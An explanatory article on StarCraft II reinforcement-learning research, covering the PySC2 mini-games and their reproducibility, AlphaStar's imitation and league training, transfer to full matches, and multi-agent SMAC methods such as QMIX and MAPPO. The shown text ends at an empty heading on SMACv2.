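Researchers usually test a machine learning system on examples it didn't see during training, but the mini-games have no separate test set. An agent trains on a map and then plays more episodes on the same map for its final score. The shards may lie in new places, but the terrain, unit types and enemy behaviour stay the same. The game is also mostly deterministic. Vinyals and colleagues name slight variations in weapon speed and the order in which units update as its two main random elements.

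An agent can play about 42 million episodes of a two-minute mini-game in 10 billion steps, which is plenty to learn habits that work only on one map. On FindAndDefeatZerglings, MicroStar learned to lead its marines clockwise around the centre. That route is sensible on an open map with the marines in the middle, but it might be useless if they started in a corner or had to get around a cliff. The score doesn't show whether an agent can search or has just learned a good route.

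In DeepMind's Box-World puzzle, the control agent solved many levels like those in training but failed almost completely on longer ones, a weakness that testing only on familiar levels would have missed. In the mini-games, Zambaldi and colleagues tested agents on conditions that differed from training only once, by changing the number of marines on CollectMineralShards. The published chart averages only the ten best seeds, so a typical agent probably did worse than the chart indicates.

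Anyone with the map editor could make similar tests for the other mini-games by moving the starting positions or changing the number of enemies. But no agreed set of altered maps exists, so different groups' results would be hard to compare.

### Can researchers still reproduce the results?

Ring and others have matched several of the 2017 scores. No other group appears to have reproduced the 2018 scores, and doing so would take a very large amount of computation.

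Anyone who tries now will probably also use a different version of the game. PySC2 works with any version of StarCraft II from 3.16.1 onwards, according to DeepMind, and Blizzard has changed the game many times since. An update that makes marines stronger could raise an agent's combat scores without any improvement in its learning. DI-engine's copy of the SMAC documentation warns that performance is not always comparable between versions, and that the original SMAC results come from version 4.6.2, not 4.10. The warning also applies to the mini-games, which use the same game program and whose human scores date from 2017.

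The operating system has become another obstacle. DeepMind originally tested PySC2 thoroughly only on Linux, and Ring recommended Linux for *Reaver* because it was faster and more stable. By 2026, Panda and colleagues considered their StarCraft II scenarios reliably reproducible on Windows and macOS, but described Linux support as less stable and inconsistently maintained. This is a problem for anyone using a large computing cluster, since most clusters run Linux.

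PySC2 has changed little in recent years. DeepMind released version 4.0.0 in July 2022, and it was still the current release in November 2026. DeepMind offers a general build for Python 3, but its builds for specific Python versions stop at 3.10. Ecosyste.ms' *StarCraft II Learning Environment*, an entry in an index of open-source software, dates the last code change to 23 July 2024 and lists 62 open issues. Ecosyste.ms last updated the entry in August 2025, when DeepMind had not archived the project to mark it as closed.

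Some of the open issues are serious. In September 2023, the user expenses (2023) reported in *TypeError* that neither the released package nor the latest code would run. The error message typically comes from a clash with newer versions of protobuf, a library that PySC2 uses to exchange data with the game. In spring 2024, Google DeepMind's *Issues*, the project's list of bug reports, still included a problem from October 2020 that could make matches with several agents time out partway through. The seven mini-games have only one agent each, so that bug shouldn't affect them.

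A researcher can often get around such problems by installing older versions of Python and the libraries. It also helps if the original researchers published more than a score. Ring released the trained networks, settings and complete training logs for the six mini-games that *Reaver* learned, so others can run the same agents without retraining them.

### Why use the mini-games at all?

The mini-games take little computation to run. Vinyals and colleagues measured 1,600 to 2,000 game updates a second on CollectMineralShards with a single processor thread, compared with 200 to 700 on a map for full matches. A two-minute episode has 1,920 updates at normal speed, so simulating it takes about one second. A researcher with one computer can test an idea overnight, although reaching expert scores takes far longer. *StarCraft II Build Order Optimization using Deep Reinforcement Learning* used BuildMarines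 partly because training on it takes little computation.

The scores are most reliable when the differences between them are large. Better test episodes or a different Grandmaster would not account for the difference between 6 marines and 123. Many of the problems with comparing published results disappear when one group trains both agents on the same computer, with the same controls, game version and number of runs.

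The mini-games can also show what an agent is doing wrong. In about half of the early runs on DefeatRoaches, MicroStar learned to keep its marines away from the enemy and wait for time to run out. Its score settled at 0, which is better than attacking clumsily and losing every marine. Prins could recognise these runs from the rewards in the first 15 minutes of training.

MicroStar's low average of 16 on FindAndDefeatZerglings had a similar cause. The agent searched well for about a minute, but once it had lost a marine or all three were damaged, it made the marines stand still for the rest of the episode. It had learned to protect its marines, because losing one subtracted a point, instead of searching for the many zerglings it could still have found.

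## Does skill in the mini-games carry over to the full game?

Nobody seems to have shown that skill in the mini-games carries over to the full game. In 2017, the algorithm that learned most of the mini-games failed to win a single full match against the easiest built-in opponent. Two years later, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level by imitating human players and then competing against other agents, with no reported practice on the mini-games. Some network designs that worked in the mini-games reappear in full-game agents, but hardly anyone has tested whether training an agent on the mini-games first helps it play full matches.

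### The failure of 2017

Vinyals and colleagues used a map that professionals play on to train the three A3C networks from their mini-game experiments. Both sides played Terran, and a match counted as a tie if neither had won after 30 minutes. The opponent was StarCraft II's easiest built-in player, which follows hand-written rules, and a person with little experience can beat it.

"StarCraft II: A New Challenge for Reinforcement Learning" describes agents trained on the full game with two different rewards. The first was the result of the match. No agent trained with it found a workable strategy, but the best one, a FullyConv network without memory, learned to avoid losing. Terran buildings can fly, and a player loses only when every building is destroyed, so the agent lifted its buildings out of the opponent's reach and waited for a tie. It had never won a match, so a tie was the best result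 it had experienced.

The second reward was the game's running score for each player, which adds up unspent resources, finished upgrades, and all units and buildings that are alive or in production. If workers bring in 50 minerals, the score rises by 50. Spending those minerals on a new worker leaves the score unchanged, because the worker adds 50 points. If the worker dies, the score falls. Mining therefore raises the score immediately, while building an army doesn't raise it and risks lowering it later if units die. Most agents left their starting workers to mine and built nothing, as they had on CollectMineralsAndGas.

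Winning the match was the right goal, but the agents never managed it. They got plenty of feedback from the running score, but could raise it without doing anything to win.

### What a match adds

An average full match is only slightly longer than BuildMarines, the longest mini-game, but it gives one result at the end instead of a reward for every marine. The human matches that Mathieu and colleagues collected lasted about 11 minutes on average, or 15,000 game updates. An agent that acts every eight updates makes about 1,900 decisions in that time, compared with 1,800 in BuildMarines. With a discount factor of 0.99, a win 1,900 decisions away is worth less than a hundred-millionth of its full value.

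A match also forces the agent to choose between its economy and its army. In DefeatRoaches the agent is given its marines, and in BuildMarines nobody attacks. The best plan for BuildMarines is to spend heavily on workers and barracks early, because only the number of marines built in fifteen minutes counts. In a match, a player who did the same could lose before the workers and barracks had produced enough units for defence. How much to spend on defence depends on when the opponent will attack, which the player has to find out by scouting. FindAndDefeatZerglings involves searching under fog of war, but the zerglings stand still, so the agent has no enemy plans to discover.

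Finally, a good opponent adapts, and strategies in StarCraft II can form cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that gets better at beating one opponent may get worse against another. No mini-game has this problem, since roaches fight the same way however well the marines play.

### How AlphaStar learned to play

DeepMind responded by training AlphaStar on human play first, as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). They trained a network to predict what people did in 971,000 recorded matches, all by players in the top 22 per cent, then trained it further on 16,000 wins by very strong players. In matches between two Protoss players (the third race), this second step raised the network's win rate against the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat from 87 to 96 per cent. Even before any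 reinforcement learning, imitation had made AlphaStar far stronger than the agents of 2017.

Reinforcement learning then improved the network, with the match result as the main reward and no discount. To keep the agent close to human play, the designers penalised it when its action probabilities drifted from those of the imitation network. In some matches they also rewarded it for following a strategy from a human recording, such as the first 20 units and buildings the player made.

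Human strategies help because an agent is unlikely to discover a new one by accident. For example, if an agent that fights well with ground troops tries aircraft, it will at first build them too late and fly them badly, so it will lose more often and go back to ground troops. Using aircraft well takes a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps, which random experiments almost never produce.

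The designers also gave the critic, the part of the network that predicts the result, information about the opponent's side during training. The policy received only the information available to a player, and the critic is not used in real matches. Against a fixed set of test opponents, agents trained with this extra information won 82 per cent of their matches on average, compared with 22 per cent for agents trained without it.

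### The league

An agent that trains only against its latest self can cycle through strategies, forgetting how to beat older ones as it learns to beat its current one. AlphaStar therefore trained in a league that regularly saved frozen copies of its agents as future opponents. By the end of training, the league contained almost 900 players.

The league picked opponents mainly by how much trouble they caused. If x is an agent's chance of beating a particular opponent, the probability of playing that opponent next is

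(1 − x)ᵖ / Σ (1 − x)ᵖ

where the sum runs over all the candidates, and a larger p puts more weight on the hardest ones. Take p = 2 and three opponents that the agent beats 90, 50 and 20 per cent of the time. Their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the agent plays them in about 1, 28 and 71 per cent of its matches. It wastes little time on opponents it already beats.

Three kinds of agent trained in the league:

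- The main agents, one for each race, were the ones DeepMind wanted to make strong. They played 35 per cent of their matches against current agents and most of the rest against past players.
- Main exploiters played against the main agents to find their weaknesses. They didn't need to be good at anything else.
- League exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

DeepMind periodically reset the exploiters to the imitation network so that they would look for new weaknesses. An exploiter's strategy might lose to any competent opponent, but it forced the main agents to learn a defence.

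In smaller experiments on a single map, agents trained by self-play alone were almost as strong as agents trained on a mixture of self-play and games against past opponents. But against their own earlier versions, the self-play agents had a worst win rate of 46 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for agents trained on the mixture. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' Elo rating, a measure of strength based on match results, from 1,540 to 1,824. Across the full league, the researchers counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 that involved main agents alone.

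AlphaStar's twelve learning agents each trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's specialised processors. DeepMind then entered the main agents in Blizzard's online ranking under anonymous accounts. They earned ratings of 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, above 99.8 per cent of ranked players. The version trained only by imitation averaged 3,699, above 84 per cent of players. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues note that these matches don't show how AlphaStar would fare against people who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses.

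### Could it have done without human data?

The same smaller experiments included agents that learned without any human data. These agents were rated 149, on a scale where a player that never acts gets 0, the easiest built-in opponent gets 418 and the strongest one that doesn't cheat gets 603. Agents trained only by imitation reached 936, and those trained with the full combination of imitation and reinforcement learning reached 1,540.

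These runs lasted up to 10 billion steps, the same as the training runs behind the expert mini-game scores of 2018. That much trial and error was enough for an agent to build 123 marines on BuildMarines, but not enough to play as well as the easiest opponent in the full game, even with AlphaStar's much better network. The comparison isn't exact, because the two sets of agents used different controls and the full-game agents trained against each other. Still, the gap is so large that weak networks and short training can't be the only reasons for the 2017 failure.

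### Did the mini-games help to build AlphaStar?

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues do not describe any training or testing on the mini-games. They cite Zambaldi and colleagues' relational agent once, in a list of research on sub-problems such as micromanagement and base economy.

Both agents use self-attention, an LSTM for memory, an actor-critic algorithm with IMPALA's correction for outdated experience, and a policy that chooses an action's arguments one after another. AlphaStar applies attention to a list of units instead of an 8 by 8 grid of cells, so two marines standing side by side remain separate. It then combines the list with the spatial view by placing what it has computed about each unit at that unit's position on a map.

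Vinyals and Babuschkin worked on both projects, so lessons from the mini-games may well have influenced AlphaStar. But the mini-games were at most one source of ideas among several, since self-attention was already a standard tool in language processing and the team chose AlphaStar's components by how well they imitated human players.

The order of events also suggests that an agent need not master the mini-games before the full game. In December 2018, an early AlphaStar won all ten of its matches against two professionals, although it had a wider view of the map and looser limits on its actions than the final version. The best mini-game agents DeepMind had published by then, from six months earlier, gathered only about two thirds as much as the Grandmaster on CollectMineralsAndGas, a much simpler economic task.

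### Still one controller

In the title of the AlphaStar paper, the agents in "multi-agent reinforcement learning" are the rival players in the league. Within a match, one network receives all the information available to its side and commands every unit, so individual marines have no policies of their own, just as in DefeatRoaches.

AlphaStar's controls differ from those of the mini-games, though. It uses a version of the raw interface with a movable camera, and it receives little more than the position and owner of enemy units outside the camera's view. DeepMind also limited it to 22 separate actions in any five seconds. A mini-game agent that had learned to work a cursor could not have used this interface without changes.

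### Cheaper routes to the full game

Few laboratories could afford training on AlphaStar's scale, so other researchers made the full game easier to learn, mostly by scripting part of it or using recordings of human games.

*Modular Architecture for StarCraft II with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2018) divides a player into modules. One neural network decides what to build and another where to send the army. Hand-written scripts manage the workers, control the fighting and play a standard opening for the first two minutes. The networks choose from macros, which are ready-made sequences of commands. To build a new base, for example, a network makes one choice, and a script finds the site, moves the camera, selects a worker and places the building.

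The building network and the army network were both trained with A3C, the same algorithm that had failed in 2017, and were again updated after every 40 decisions. But the building network acted only once every five seconds and the army network once every ten, so 40 decisions covered about three minutes for the first and more than six for the second. For DeepMind's agents, 40 decisions covered about 14 seconds at the game's "fast" speed. The reward was the change in the difference between the two sides' supply, a measure of how many units each has. Unlike the running score used in 2017, this reward increased when the opponent lost troops.

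The modular agent trained against copies of itself and some scripted players. Under fog of war, it won 92 per cent of 100 matches against the fifth of the ten built-in difficulty levels, 49 per cent against the sixth and 60 per cent against the seventh. It may have done better against the seventh than the sixth because the built-in players follow fixed rules, so a strategy can happen to work better against a stronger one.

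*TStarBots* (2018) relied even more heavily on scripts, with 165 macro-actions. Its agents beat all ten levels of the built-in AI, including the three that cheat by seeing the whole map or getting extra resources. They did far better than DeepMind's agents had in 2017, but the scripts gave them much of what a new player has to learn. An agent that relies on scripts also can't invent a manoeuvre that no macro allows.

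Learning from recordings avoids this limit. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu and colleagues trained agents only on a fixed set of human matches. An agent that simply imitated the human players won 88 per cent of its matches against the game's built-in AI at the seventh difficulty level. The better agents also learned to predict the winner from a position, and used these predictions to favour the more promising human actions. One of these agents won 98 per cent.

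This improvement worked only once. When the researchers evaluated the improved policy and tried to improve it again, the agents got worse. Recordings show only what happened after the moves that people made, so an agent that drifts towards other moves has no evidence about them and can badly overrate them. An agent that plays its own matches would soon discover this error by losing.

The best agent trained on recordings won 95 per cent of its matches against the built-in opponent and the final AlphaStar won 100 per cent, but their ratings were 1,578 and 2,968. A high win rate against the built-in opponent is therefore weak evidence that an agent could beat a good human. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* includes an estimate that the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat is no better than a fairly ordinary regular player.

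In that thesis, Opanowicz used a single PC to train a network on 18,000 recordings and then improve it with reinforcement learning against built-in opponents. The agent has the same cursor, camera and feature layers as in the mini-games, and it uses the relational agent's attention over grid cells. This is the clearest case of a mini-game design being used in full matches, although Opanowicz trained the network from scratch on human play. The agent beat the built-in opponent at the second difficulty level almost every time but rarely at the fifth.

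Recent work has turned to language models. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pairs a language model with a second model that predicts the state of the match five seconds ahead. The language model proposes an action and can revise it after seeing the prediction. With the larger of two language models, the system won 40 to 50 per cent of matches against levels five to seven, up from 20 to 25 per cent without the predictions. Each figure comes from only 20 matches, so a win rate of 50 per cent has a standard error of 11 percentage points. The game also pauses while the language model decides, which removes much of the time pressure.

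The table compares the agents. Researchers use different names for the same built-in opponents, so the table numbers them from 1 to 10, and those numbered 8 to 10 cheat.

| Agent | What it learns | Matches | Win rate against built-in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyals and colleagues, 2017 | Everything, by trial and error | Terran only, one map | No wins against level 1 |
| Lee and colleagues, 2018 | What to build and where to send the army | Zerg only, fog of war | 92% against level 5, 60% against level 7 |
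| *TStarBots*, 2018 | Play built on 165 scripted macro-actions | Full matches | Beat levels 1 to 10 |
| AlphaStar, final version, 2019 | Everything, from recordings and then a league | All races | 100% against level 7 |
| Opanowicz, 2021 | Everything, from recordings and then trial and error | Protoss against all races, one map | 98% against level 2, 54–72% against level 3, 1–6% against level 5 |
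| Mathieu and colleagues, 2023 | Everything, from recordings only | All races, ten maps | Up to 98% against level 7 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | To predict the next five seconds for a language model | Terran only, one small map | 40–50% against levels 5 to 7 |

### Tests of transfer

None of these agents started from a network trained on the mini-games. Zambaldi and colleagues described the mini-games as "representative of the mechanics of the full game", but didn't test their agents on a full match.

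Alghanem and P G came close to a direct test. They transferred trained networks between mini-games with some success, and they trained an agent on Simple64, a small map for full matches, but they didn't transfer a mini-game network to Simple64. They suggested trying this with a BuildMarines network in future work, though their own BuildMarines agent had never built a marine, so its network had little useful learning to transfer.

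Transfer between small battles can work very well. *StarCraft Micromanagement with Reinforcement Learning and Curriculum Transfer Learning* (Shao, Zhu and Zhao, 2018) describes training a team of three Goliaths, a kind of armoured walker, in the first StarCraft. When trained from scratch, the team won no battles in the first 1,800 episodes, and its win rate was still below 60 per cent after 4,000. When training started from a network trained on an easier battle, the team won some battles early on and eventually won every battle. Both scenarios require the same moving and shooting skills, so this result gives little evidence about transfer to a match in which the agent must first gather resources to build its army.

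*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for StarCraft by Abstract Forward Models and Transfer Learning* (2019) provides more relevant evidence. Its agents trained first in a hand-made, much simplified model of the game and then in StarCraft II. They learned to beat the built-in AI at its seventh difficulty level with each of the three races. Practice in a simpler game can therefore prepare an agent for full matches. But this simpler game represented a whole match in abstract form, whereas a mini-game keeps StarCraft's details and leaves out most of the match.

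Results from the modular agent of Lee and colleagues support the same distinction. They trained the building network and the army network separately, each in full matches with a script doing the other's job, then combined the two and trained them in turn. The combined agent won 86 per cent of matches against the fifth level without fog of war. When both networks learned from scratch at the same time, they won 25 per cent. Learning one skill at a time helped a great deal, but each network learned its skill in full matches, against an opponent that could punish a bad choice.

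The mini-games in their present form are probably poor practice for a full match. An agent could learn useful basics from them, such as selecting units and concentrating fire, but it would also learn habits it would have to drop, such as never preparing for an attack. A fair test would need little compute by current standards. A researcher could train one agent on BuildMarines and DefeatRoaches and then on full matches, and train another for the same total number of steps on full matches alone. If both had the same network and controls, the difference in their win rates would show whether the mini-games had helped.

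## What changes when each unit is its own agent?

When each unit is its own agent, no agent sees the whole battle or can give orders to the others. The agents have to cooperate, which the mini-games don't require because one network commands every unit. In 2019, SMAC turned small StarCraft II battles into a test of cooperation. Within about two years, well-tuned agents were winning nearly all of them. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) then found that agents could win many of the battles while seeing almost nothing, and built a harder version, SMACv2. Strong methods from 2025 and 2026 still lose between 20% and 40% of the SMACv2 battles their developers tested them on.

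### Why DefeatRoaches doesn't test cooperation

DeepMind's relational agent scored far above the Grandmaster on DefeatRoaches, but it never had to predict which roach another marine would attack, because it chose the targets for all nine marines. Its score shows how well a single controller can handle the whole group, but doesn't measure how well the marines would work together if a separate agent controlled each one.

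Even a simple tactic like concentrating fire would be much harder for separate agents to discover. If each of nine marines picks one of the four roaches at random, the chance that they all pick the same one is 4 × (1/4)⁹, or 1 in 65,536. An untrained agent with a cursor needs only one random click on a roach once it has selected the group.

StarCraft doesn't require units to act separately. Samvelyan and colleagues imposed this restriction because it matters in other settings, such as teams of drones or self-driving cars that can't share everything they see.

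### The decentralised problem

Researchers call this kind of task a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Samvelyan and colleagues write it as

G = ⟨S, U, P, r, Z, O, n, γ⟩

- n is the number of agents.
- S is the set of possible states. A state s describes the whole battle, including units that some agents can't see.
- U is the set of actions. Each agent a chooses an action uᵃ, and the choices of all n agents form the joint action **u**.
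- P(s′ | s, **u**) is the probability that the joint action leads from state s to state s′.
- r(s, **u**) is the reward, a single number that the whole team shares.
- Z is the set of possible observations, and O(s, a) determines which of them agent a receives in state s.
- γ is the discount factor, as before.

Each agent has a policy πᵃ(uᵃ | τᵃ), where τᵃ is the history of what that agent has observed and done. The aim is to find the n policies that together give the highest expected return. If n is 1, this is an ordinary problem with hidden information, like finding zerglings in the fog. With more agents, no policy may use another agent's history, so an agent often has to act without knowing something a teammate has seen.

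The shared reward makes it harder to assign credit. In the mini-games, an agent has to work out which of its past actions earned a point. When each unit is its own agent, it also has to work out whether its own action mattered. For example, if eight marines kill a roach and a ninth doesn't help, all nine get the same reward.

Each agent's surroundings also change during training because its teammates are learning too. Suppose a marine learns to fall back when it is hurt because a teammate steps in front of it. If the teammate then learns to stay back, the same retreat stops working.

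Finding the best policies for a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, which means no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But this worst-case difficulty doesn't make any particular benchmark hard in practice, as Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, so a battle can fit the definition of a Dec-POMDP and still have an easy solution.

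### How SMAC works

SMAC has a standard set of 14 battle scenarios. It runs on SC2LE but uses the raw interface, so agents need no cursor. Each agent sees other units only within a radius of nine game units around its own, and receives their distance, relative position, health, shield and type. It cannot tell a teammate outside this radius from a dead one.

At each step, an agent can stop, move north, south, east or west, or attack a particular enemy within six game units. A "no-op" action, which does nothing, is only for dead units. Agents can see further than they can shoot, so they have to learn to approach enemies. Samvelyan and colleagues also switched off the game's automatic return fire for the learning side, so that agents had to learn when to shoot.

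The enemy is the game's built-in AI at its seventh difficulty level, the highest that doesn't cheat. It follows a script and attacks as soon as the battle begins. The agents win if they kill every enemy before time runs out. A timeout counts as a defeat, so they can't succeed by hiding.

By default, the team gets points for damage, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for winning. SMAC scales these points so that a team can get at most around 20 in a battle. A simpler option gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

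### DefeatRoaches with nine agents

DefeatRoaches isn't part of SMAC, but it is easy to recast in the same form, as a single battle between nine marines and four roaches.

| | DefeatRoaches, 2017 | The same battle in SMAC's form |
|---|---|---|
| Learning agents | 1 | 9 |
| What an agent sees | The whole screen | Units within 9 game units of its marine |
| Choice at each step | One command through the cursor | One of 10 actions for each marine |
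| Reward | +10 per roach killed, −1 per marine lost | Damage, kills and a bonus for winning |
| End of the episode | After 120 seconds and any number of waves | When one side is dead or time runs out |
| Main result | Average score | Percentage of battles won |

Each marine has ten actions: no-op, stop, four moves and an attack for each of the four roaches. Nine marines would therefore have 10⁹, or a billion, joint actions. The true number is smaller because a living marine can't use no-op or attack a roach that is out of range. Even with all four roaches in range, nine living marines have 9⁹, or about 387 million, joint actions.

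With nine units and ten actions each, a single policy that listed every joint action would need a billion probabilities, while nine separate policies would need 90 in total. The number of joint actions doesn't by itself rule out central control, because a single network would also need only 90 probabilities if it chose the nine orders one after another, as AlphaStar does with the parts of an action.

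The harder problem is that each marine has a limited view. Suppose the marines stand in a line, one game unit apart, and a roach approaches from one end. When it is six game units from the nearest marine, that marine can shoot it. The next three can see it but are too far away to shoot it, and the other five can't see it.

A single controller would send all eight other marines forward. With separate agents, the five on the left have to join a fight they can't see. They can see their teammates, though, and might learn to follow when the marines on the right start moving, which would be a simple form of cooperation without messages.

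The difference in rewards also affects what the agents are likely to learn. The mini-game's penalty for lost marines can teach an agent to hide from the roaches, as MicroStar often did. SMAC's default reward has no such penalty, so a clumsy attack earns more than hiding.

However, the team can earn a large reward without winning. A roach has 145 hit points, so the marines can earn at most about 4 × 145 + 4 × 10 + 200 = 820 points, which SMAC would scale to 20. If they kill three roaches and then all die, they lose the battle but still get at least 3 × 145 + 3 × 10 = 465 points, or 11.3 after scaling, which is more than half the maximum.

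### Training together, acting apart

Most successful SMAC agents use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm can use the full state and every agent's observations, because the simulation makes them available. Afterwards, each agent must act only on its own past observations and actions. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games*, found this to be the dominant approach in the games they reviewed. The alternatives are to centralise both stages, as in the mini-games, or neither.

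Independent Q-learning is a simple method that centralises neither training nor execution. Each agent learns a value Qₐ(τₐ, uₐ), its estimate of the return if it takes action uₐ after history τₐ, and picks the action with the highest value. Each agent treats its teammates as part of the environment, so its estimates can become unreliable as their behaviour changes.

COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) uses central information to assign credit to each agent. A shared critic predicts the return for the joint action, then averages its predictions over the actions one agent could have taken, with its teammates' actions unchanged. If the prediction is 12 for the actual joint action and the average is 9, the agent gets a credit of 3. A marine walking in circles gets a credit near zero if the team would have done equally well with the marine's other actions.

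QMIX instead learns one value for the team, Q_tot, from the values of the separate agents. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, require that

∂Q_tot / ∂Qₐ ≥ 0 for every agent a.

This means that raising one agent's value can never lower the team's value. Suppose two marines can each attack or retreat. Marine 1 values attacking at 3 and retreating at 1, while marine 2 values attacking at 2 and retreating at 4. If the team's value in this state is Q_tot = 2Q₁ + 0.5Q₂, the four joint actions are worth:

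| | Marine 2 attacks | Marine 2 retreats |
|---|---|---|
| Marine 1 attacks | 7 | 8 |
| Marine 1 retreats | 3 | 4 |

The best joint action is for marine 1 to attack and marine 2 to retreat. Each marine would choose its part of that joint action using only its own values, so nobody has to search through the joint actions or tell the marines what to do.

A mixing network combines the agents' values. It can represent more complicated functions than a weighted sum, but its weights can't be negative, which guarantees the condition above. A second network sets these weights from the full state, so one marine's value can count for more in some situations than in others. An earlier method, VDN (value decomposition networks), adds the agents' values and doesn't use the full state.

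QMIX trains all these networks together by moving Q_tot towards the target

y = r + γ max Q_tot(s′, **u**′).

The training target for Q_tot is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best joint action in the next state. In the example, marine 1's value has four times the weight of marine 2's, so an error in Q_tot produces a gradient four times as large for marine 1's value. QMIX uses these weights to divide responsibility for the shared reward. After training, the agents no longer need the mixing network.

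The condition prevents QMIX from representing some kinds of teamwork. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Harding and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which two robots earn 12 if both choose the first action, −12 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. A robot should therefore take the first action only if the other robot does too. But QMIX has to rank each robot's actions in an order that doesn't depend on what the other robot does at that moment, so it can settle on a reward of 0 instead of 12.

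This weakness seems to matter little in SMAC. When Hu and colleagues tuned several methods in the same way, QMIX averaged 94.9 per cent on the harder tasks they tested, while QPLEX and WQMIX, which relax the condition, averaged 92.5 and 90.5. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests this is because SMAC's rewards almost satisfy the condition. A marine that damages an enemy usually earns the team points whatever the other marines do.

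The other standard method is MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, which improves a policy in limited steps. With a typical limit of 20 per cent, if an action has a probability of 50 per cent and turns out well, raising its probability beyond 60 per cent in that update doesn't improve the training objective any further. In MAPPO, each agent's policy uses local observations, but the critic also receives information about the whole battle. AlphaStar's critic similarly received information about the opponent during training. In independent PPO (IPPO), the critic receives only local observations.

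### From 2019 to saturation

Samvelyan and colleagues ran every method five times on each scenario and tested the agents in 32 battles at a time. Averaged over the 14 scenarios, QMIX won 65 per cent of its battles, VDN 53 per cent, independent Q-learning 31 per cent and COMA 18 per cent. A hand-written script that sent the whole team to attack the nearest enemy won 19 per cent, even though it was not bound by the limits on what each unit can see.

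The averages combine very different results. QMIX won at least 97 per cent of its battles on the five easiest scenarios and 3 per cent or fewer on three of the hardest. In "corridor", one of those three, six zealots (Protoss soldiers that fight at close range) must learn to block a narrow passage so that 24 zerglings can't surround them.

Within two years, most of these failures had disappeared. Hu and colleagues kept QMIX's basic design but changed the optimiser, which turns errors into weight changes. On some maps, they also gave the agents more time to explore at random. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) got similar results with MAPPO in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*. The table shows win rates on some of the scenarios.

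| Scenario | Learning team against enemy | Attack-nearest script | QMIX, 2019 | QMIX, tuned | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z | 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against the same | 42% | 97% | 100% | 97% |
| 10m_vs_11m | 10 marines against 11 | 12% | 97% | 100% | 97% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 marines against 6 | 0% | 70% | 90% | 89% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 marines against 30 | 0% | 49% | 100% | 94% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against one more zealot | 0% | 2% | 93% | 84% |
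| 6h_vs_8z | 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 0% | 3% | 93% | 88% |
| corridor | 6 zealots against 24 zerglings | 0% | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Over all 14 scenarios, tuned QMIX averages 98 per cent and MAPPO 96 per cent, which leaves little room to show that a new method is better. But these figures are favourable, as Hu and colleagues tuned QMIX separately for each scenario and reported the best results. MAPPO's win rate on 3s5z_vs_3s6z had a standard deviation of 34 percentage points between training runs, so some runs must have gone much worse than others.

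IPPO's win rate averages 93 per cent, three points below MAPPO's. It does clearly worse on 27m_vs_30m, with 70 per cent to MAPPO's 94, but on the other maps the global information that MAPPO's critic receives makes little difference. This was an early sign that SMAC might not require much reasoning about what teammates can see.

SMAC can still separate methods when researchers limit the training data. *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares how quickly agents learn, and found even some of the easier maps hard with few samples. Results also depend on the set-up. *MAGIC* (2026) reports a 55 per cent win rate for MAPPO on the corridor map, where Yu and colleagues had reported 100 per cent. Beating a weakly tuned version of MAPPO is therefore poor evidence of progress.

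### Winning without looking

Ellis and colleagues tested whether SMAC agents need observations by training "open-loop" agents that received only the current time step and their own identity. Such an agent can learn to move left at step 5 and attack enemy 3 at step 12, but it cannot observe where the enemies are or how much health its teammates have. For comparison, "closed-loop" agents also received the usual observations.

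Open-loop MAPPO did as well as closed-loop MAPPO on four scenarios, including 3s5z and the battle between two armies of zerglings and banelings. It also won many battles on 27m_vs_30m, though clearly fewer than agents with observations. Open-loop QMIX did well on some maps where open-loop MAPPO failed. Both open-loop methods failed on only four scenarios: 5m_vs_6m, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, 6h_vs_8z and corridor.

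Ellis and colleagues let the open-loop agents keep the mask of available actions. The mask allows an attack only when the enemy is in range, so the agents could infer something about where the enemies were. They had no information about health or about enemies beyond shooting range.

A fixed list of orders can win on many SMAC maps because the battles are so repetitive. The units start in the same places each time, and the enemy follows the same script. If nothing in a battle were random, a list that won once would win every time. StarCraft II does have a little randomness, but not enough on those maps to make the list fail.

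A benchmark of decentralised control has a serious problem if the same events happen in every battle. Local observation is supposed to be difficult because an agent has to infer what it can't see, but the agent can then learn during training what will happen and when. The agents also don't need to respond to each other, because each can memorise its own part. A high win rate then shows only that training found a good fixed sequence of actions for each agent.

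Ellis and colleagues found further evidence in the values that QMIX had learned. They trained a second network to predict the team's value from the time step alone, without any information about the units. On every scenario tested except 5m_vs_6m, the typical error was less than 12 per cent of the average value, so the time elapsed was nearly enough to tell how well the battle was going.

MoveToBeacon is the simplest mini-game, but it is harder than SMAC to play without observations. Each new beacon appears in a different place, so an agent has to look at the screen to find it. SMAC has more agents and more difficult tactics, but neither feature forces the agents to use their observations.

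### What SMACv2 changed

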